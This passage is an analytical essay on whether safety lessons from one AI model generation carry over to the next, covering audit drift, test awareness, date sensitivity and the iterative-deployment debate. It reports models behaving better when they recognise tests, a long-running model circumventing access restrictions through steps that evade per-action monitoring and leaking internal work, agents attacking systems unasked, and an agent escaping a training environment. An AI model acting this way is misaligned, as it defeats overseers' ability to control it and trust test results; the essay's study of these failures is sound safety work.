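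Even a well-run test describes only the model as it was on the day of the test. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how quickly such results go out of date by running the same fairness audit three times, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. In 248,400 requests, models from five companies decided whether to invest in a start-up and how much. Each comparison kept the same business pitch and changed only the founder's name, gender, origin and university.

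By the second round, only one of the four original models, the dated snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available under the same name and by the same route. Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts as a year earlier. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested, and its preference for French names over White American ones had fallen from 0.30 to zero. The nine effects in the audit had changed significantly as a group, though no individual change passed the strictest test. The cause remains unknown because Facchini hadn't recorded the model name the server returned in 2025.

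The other comparison was between the four original models and their successors. Every model in every round favoured founders from elite universities, but the preference took different forms. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave the ones it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported that the bias had fallen by about two-thirds. Three of the four successors, including DeepSeek's, were tested a year after the originals, so changes over that year, rather than the new model, may explain some of the difference.

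The general finding that these models favour elite universities held for 13 months and across five companies, but the exact figures changed. A company could reasonably keep the general finding as a failure-class lesson, while a figure such as 0.47 needs a date and model version beside it.

Sometimes a provider redirects an old model name to a different model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It announced this in its changelog, but the responses didn't show the change. Anyone who audited gemini-3.7-flash in September tested a different model from the one that now handles requests under that name.

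Companies can also change how they run a model without replacing it. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the same model's output. Anthropic put Fable 5 back into service on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. In Facchini's audit, the newer Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, while its name stayed the same. Facchini ran the model only once in each round and can't say whether Anthropic changed something or the model simply varies that much. Someone testing an old lesson can reduce this doubt by running the same test several times in one week to see how much the results vary when nothing is supposed to have changed.

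New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year. None of the companies Facchini studied promises more than six months' notice before withdrawing a model, and in the two cases Facchini could check, the company had promised six months but gave three. Facchini therefore proposes tying each audit to a model version. Each response would identify the version that produced it, and a withdrawal notice, a redirect or a change in the server's identifying code would trigger a new audit, however recent the last one was.

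A company can apply the same idea to its own lessons without waiting for a law. Fern's engineers could record that a named snapshot of Fern 3, tested on 12 May without the line about confirmation numbers, invented no bookings in 600 conversations. They could keep the full prompts with the result. When the snapshot changes, they would know the evidence has expired.

### Why a clean result can still mislead

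A model may pass an old test because the prompts were in its training data, as could have happened with counting the r's in "strawberry". Fern's engineers can check for this by rewriting the old test with different restaurants, dates and error messages. If Fern 3 passes all 50 old prompts but fails six of 50 new ones, it has probably learned the old prompts without fully overcoming the failure they test for.

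Tests written after a model's training can't have been part of it. OpenAI later added a note to its safety report on GPT-6 Astra identifying which alignment tests it had built after training. It also warned there that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A new test can still closely resemble the training material, especially when the developer has trained the model on the incident that inspired the test. The resemblance isn't always a problem. OpenAI found that models that improved on tests made from real incidents also behaved more safely in use, so at least some of what they learned applied beyond the tests.

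A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better, which makes old lessons look obsolete when they aren't. OpenAI writes that such awareness has already influenced alignment test results. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own records into tests and real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each traditional test as tests, largely because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. This is a strong reason for developers who have real conversations to test old lessons on them.

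Models seem to recognise well-known test scenarios particularly easily. Anthropic used to test its models on three scenarios meant to tempt them into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company didn't report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests. Anthropic no longer trusted the model's behaviour in them to represent what it would do in a real emergency. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for dangerous behaviour, had the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage that Ivanov quotes. It found no serious misalignment in its first tests, but the model spoke so often of being tested that Apollo concluded little from the result.

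In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Counting such remarks isn't enough, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5. A developer can at least compare how often the model fails in conversations it thinks are tests and in those it thinks are real. If it fails much more often in the second group, a good overall score is weak evidence of how the product will behave in real use.

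Small details of the set-up can change results too. For many models, software automatically adds today's date to the system prompt, so the same test sends a slightly different prompt each day. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested six open models on four standard benchmarks, changing only the date. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%. Overall scores moved by only about two percentage points because most of the changes cancelled out.

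A change of date is most likely to mislead developers who re-test a single famous prompt. If Fern 2 failed a prompt in March and Fern 3 passes it in June, the date alone could explain the difference. Zahran and colleagues examined 11 evaluation programs and leaderboards, and none holds the date constant by default. When the researchers held it constant and kept everything else the same, repeated runs gave identical answers. Fern's engineers should therefore use one date for both models, with and without the fix, and save it with the results.

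## Do failures specific to one generation weaken the case for learning by deployment?

They do weaken it, and how much depends on how different the next model is.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, contrasts two views of progress. In one, artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person) arrives in a sudden jump. Developers can then only practise for that moment, and should treat today's systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI gives the example of its own decision in 2019 to hold back the language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. In the other view, the first AGI is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI now takes this second view. It expects releases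 to teach it about safety and misuse, give society time to adapt, and let people benefit from AI sooner.

A newer statement of the case for learning by deployment is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Some staff were using a new model designed to work alone for very long periods, and it misbehaved in ways no existing test covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into tests, added monitoring and restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so developers also have to watch models in use.

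The argument depends on three premises:

1. The failures of today's models are informative about tomorrow's.
2. Developers can undo their mistakes.
3. Developers carry their lessons forward.

Failures specific to one generation are evidence against the claim that today's failures are informative about future models. If every lesson were like the ban on goblins in GPT-5.5's instructions, a developer would learn from a release only about a model it was about to retire.

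OpenAI concedes part of this. In the 2025 document, it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also says it built revision into its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dealing with severe risks, because particular safety approaches become obsolete. So the dispute is about how much carries over. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz called the document strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them.

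Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the document's burden of proof favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). He also accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. The company released GPT-2 in stages, in four sizes between February and November 2019, so it was already combining caution with learning from releases. The burden of proof matters more when lessons from one model soon stop applying to later ones. If most of a developer's evidence comes from older models, a lack of evidence that a new model is dangerous does little to show that it is safe.

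### How a stock of lessons grows

A simple model shows what is at stake. It uses θ, the carry-over rate from Benkard's study of airliners, for the share of old lessons that remain useful when the model changes. K(n) is the number of useful lessons the developer has by the end of generation n, and L is the number of new lessons that each generation yields. Then

K(n+1) = θK(n) + L

The stock stops growing when the new lessons only just replace the expired ones. At that point K = θK + L, so K = L/(1 − θ). That is 3.3L if θ is 0.7 and 1.4L if θ is 0.3. With ten new lessons per generation, the stock grows like this:

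| Generations completed | θ = 1 | θ = 0.7 | θ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| 3 | 30 | 22 | 14 |
| 5 | 50 | 28 | 14 |
| Eventually | No limit | 33 | 14 |

These values of θ are illustrative. Nobody has measured θ for AI safety lessons. The model is also optimistic, because it assumes the developer forgets nothing.

The gap is much wider on the day a new model comes out, because the developer has learned nothing from that model yet and has only the θK lessons that carried over. In the long run, that is about 23 lessons if θ is 0.7 and about four if θ is 0.3. At the lower rate, the developer would have to relearn most of what it needs from each new model, through failures that harm its users.

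A single average for θ can make the policy look worse than it is, because broad lessons tend to last longer than fixes for one model. Suppose that eight of every ten new lessons are narrow, with a θ of 0.1, and two are broad, with a θ of 0.95. Using the average, 0.27, the stock would appear to level off at about 14 lessons. But the narrow lessons level off at 8 ÷ 0.9, or about 9, and the broad ones at 2 ÷ 0.05, or 40, for a total of about 49. Getting close to that total would take dozens of generations, and after five the developer would have about 18 lessons. A developer can therefore lose most of its new lessons when the model changes and still accumulate knowledge, as long as it keeps the few broad ones.

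The model treats all lessons as equal and doesn't show how many a developer needs. If each generation can do more damage than the last, a stock of lessons that has levelled off may no longer be enough.

### What happens when releases speed up

A model that is in service for half as long will probably teach its developer less. Suppose that a developer learns one lesson a month and releases a new generation every year, with a θ of 0.7. If it switches to a release every six months, L falls from 12 to 6. The effect on θ depends on whether each new model is also only half as different from the one before:

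| | One release a year | Two a year, each half as big a change | Two a year, each as big a change as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lessons per generation (L) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Carry-over rate (θ) | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Stock levels off at | 40 | 37 | 20 |
| Useful on launch day | 28 | 31 | 14 |

The 0.84 is the square root of 0.7, because two half-sized changes should together lose as much as one full-sized change. Frequent small releases therefore do little harm to learning, and they leave the developer slightly better prepared on launch day. If models change as much in six months as they used to in twelve, the developer has half as many useful lessons. This supports OpenAI's preference for gradual change, but it doesn't support changing models faster.

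L could also fall by more than half, because some failures take weeks of conversation to develop and others, like the goblin habit, take months to diagnose. But a model with more users may reveal more failures each month, and AI can help developers find them. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope AI systems will discover new ways to make AI follow human intentions, while many safety experts doubt that such work would keep up with the growth in other abilities. OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

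The changes between models seem to be getting bigger. In November 2026, OpenAI published the perplexity of its models going back to GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and lower is better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, but a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. OpenAI's next internal model is further ahead still.

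If he is right, OpenAI learned about sycophancy and goblins while its pretraining was hardly improving. Those lessons may have lasted partly because the underlying models were so similar, and they may apply less well to the next few generations. But post-training changed a great deal in those years, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement.

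### Failures that come too late to correct

The most serious criticism comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has worked on AI risk since the 2000s. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that developers must get alignment (making an AI pursue what people intend) right on the "first critical try", because a failure at a dangerous level of intelligence would leave nobody to make a second. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) developed the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It runs roughly as follows:

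1. Developers can study and correct failures only in systems too weak to stop them.
2. A system strong enough to stop them differs from the weaker ones in ways that matter, because it has options they never had.
3. Any method of control therefore gets its first real test on a system that nobody can correct if the method fails.

They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but often can't repair once it has gone.

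This argument holds even if θ is high. A developer might carry over 99 lessons out of 100 and still face disaster if the missing one concerns a system it can no longer shut down.

OpenAI's long-running model shows that a new generation can fail in a new way. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached an access restriction, but the new one often kept looking for a way around it. Years of watching the earlier models in public use would not have revealed this. An old safeguard had also become inadequate, because OpenAI checked actions one at a time and the new model could reach a forbidden result through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI now monitors the whole sequence.

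OpenAI expects more surprises of this kind. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects further progress in pretraining to bring new and transformative capabilities that he can't predict, and he warns that current tests may not cover them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also expects today's main methods of auditing alignment to become less reliable, and models to become more aware of being tested. Process-level lessons have lasted well so far, but these changes would make some of them expire too. Responding to OpenAI's chart, Yudkowsky said that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level (quoted in Mowshowitz).

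The long-running model can also be evidence for OpenAI's side. Its failure was new, but OpenAI could still pause the model, study the failure and strengthen the safeguards. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this model had not reached the point where failures become irreversible. More examples like it won't settle the disagreement, because developers can learn only from failures they can recover from.

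### Can developers undo their mistakes?

OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but a rollback can't undo what people did on the model's advice. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the model, because anyone may have a copy.

AI agents make mistakes harder to reverse because they act on other people's systems. During an internal test, the long-running model publicly posted work that it should have shared only within OpenAI. The company quickly closed the post, but outsiders had already seen the method and started using it. That did no harm, but OpenAI would have been equally unable to take back something dangerous.

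In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses the incident involving Hugging Face, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. His forecast may be wrong, but iterative deployment depends on failures being small enough to undo, and a failure of the same type as the last one can still be too large.

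### Replies to the critics

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky that developers have to succeed on the first critical try. But he argued that they can still learn useful things from experiments and failures before then. On this view, experiments on a weak system can't prove that a method will work on a strong one, but they can rule out bad methods and suggest better ones.

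Amodei thinks the value of such experiments has risen sharply. He writes that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In terms of the stock of lessons, he is claiming that θ was very low between 2023 models and dangerous ones, and is much higher between current models and dangerous ones.

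He may be right about deception and cyberattacks, since the early models were too weak for people to learn much about either. But his comparison is too strong for other failures. Sydney broke down in long conversations in February 2023, and most of the chatbots that researchers tested in 2026 still drifted from their usual character. His view is also hard to check in advance, because the models of 2026 could seem just as primitive by 2029.

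Google DeepMind also relies on gradual change. Its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities won't jump suddenly unless inputs such as computing power and research effort do. Its researchers can then test their safety methods at each stage and look for assumptions that fail as models improve. But the assumption doesn't limit how fast the inputs grow. If AI starts to do much of the research, they could grow so quickly that a developer passes through several stages in a few months, with little time to learn from any of them.

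A second reply is that developers also learn about people and institutions from deployment, and these don't change when the model does. OpenAI's lesson that people bring chatbots deeply personal problems stayed true across several models. The 2025 document sorts AI failures into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. Lessons about misuse and disruption should carry over well, because fraudsters keep the same motives and schools take years to change their rules. This reply does much less to answer Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument is about misaligned AI.

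Defenders can also point out that some failures appear only in use. The long-running model is a good example, but OpenAI's own staff found those failures under monitoring, without a public release. This example therefore supports deployment in stages more than early release to everyone. Wider access is still necessary for finding rare failures. If 2,000 employees each completed five sessions without trouble, a failure could still occur in as many as one session in 3,300, and hundreds of millions of users would run into it constantly.

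### What developers said about pacing in 2026

In 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both began to argue for slowing down. In the middle of the year, according to The Decoder, OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could slow the development of the most advanced AI when needed. A few days earlier, Anthropic had called for the option to pause.

On 6 September Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. Later that month, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models because an agent had escaped from a closed training environment. An escape during training happens before any deployment, so a developer that relies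 on releases to learn about such failures will learn about them too late.

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the same kind of access as employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to extend the agreement worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Evaluators with this access could examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. They might also be able to tell whether a company had forgotten a lesson or had good reason to drop it, which outsiders usually can't do.

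By November, Amodei wanted laws, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for required risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

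On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made their own proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to continue building smarter AI, but want limits on how far it may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Putting the burden of proof on the developer is close to the reverse of what Brundage complained about in 2025. However, the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

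The companies also disagree about what to measure. OpenAI suggests perplexity. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considers it very useful for research but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* notes that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning. A limit based on it would therefore miss many of the changes that make a chatbot more or less sycophantic. Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them look closer to a limit than they are.

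Google has taken less part in this exchange. Mowshowitz called on other developers, naming Anthropic and Google, to publish their perplexity figures, and Anthropic published its figures on 4 December.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still prefer rules that preserve its lead.

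If a developer delays releases but keeps training at full speed, the next public model will differ more from the last one, and fewer lessons from public use will carry over. Slowing development instead makes each step smaller and gives staff more time to apply what they learned.

### Which version of the case survives

The argument for deployment in stages remains strong even if many lessons expire. A developer starts with a few monitored users, keeps the ability to stop, and widens access as the evidence improves, so it learns new lessons from the new model before most people can use it. OpenAI's 2025 document already allows for something similar, such as limiting risky models to trusted users or releasing only tools that an AI has developed.

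Releasing today's model to the public makes tomorrow's safer only if each model is similar enough to the last and staff have enough time between releases to diagnose failures and change the next round of training. Developers have often failed to meet the second condition, even when the lesson was still valid. For example, OpenAI added long simulated conversations to its safety reports three years after Sydney. Faster releases would make such delays more harmful.

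Neither version justifies deploying a model whose worst plausible failure would be irreversible. For such a model, the evidence has to come before deployment, from contained tests and from safeguards that work even if the model is misaligned. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any such evidence would be good enough, and the record of recoverable failures can't prove them wrong. But the record is still useful, because chatbots and coding agents are already harming people in ways that developers can learn to prevent.

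Developers could make the dispute less speculative by measuring θ. Before training a new generation, a company could list its current lessons and predict which will hold. It could then test each lesson on the new model, with and without the corresponding fix, and publish the results. If its predictions were often wrong, the company would have good reason to take smaller steps.
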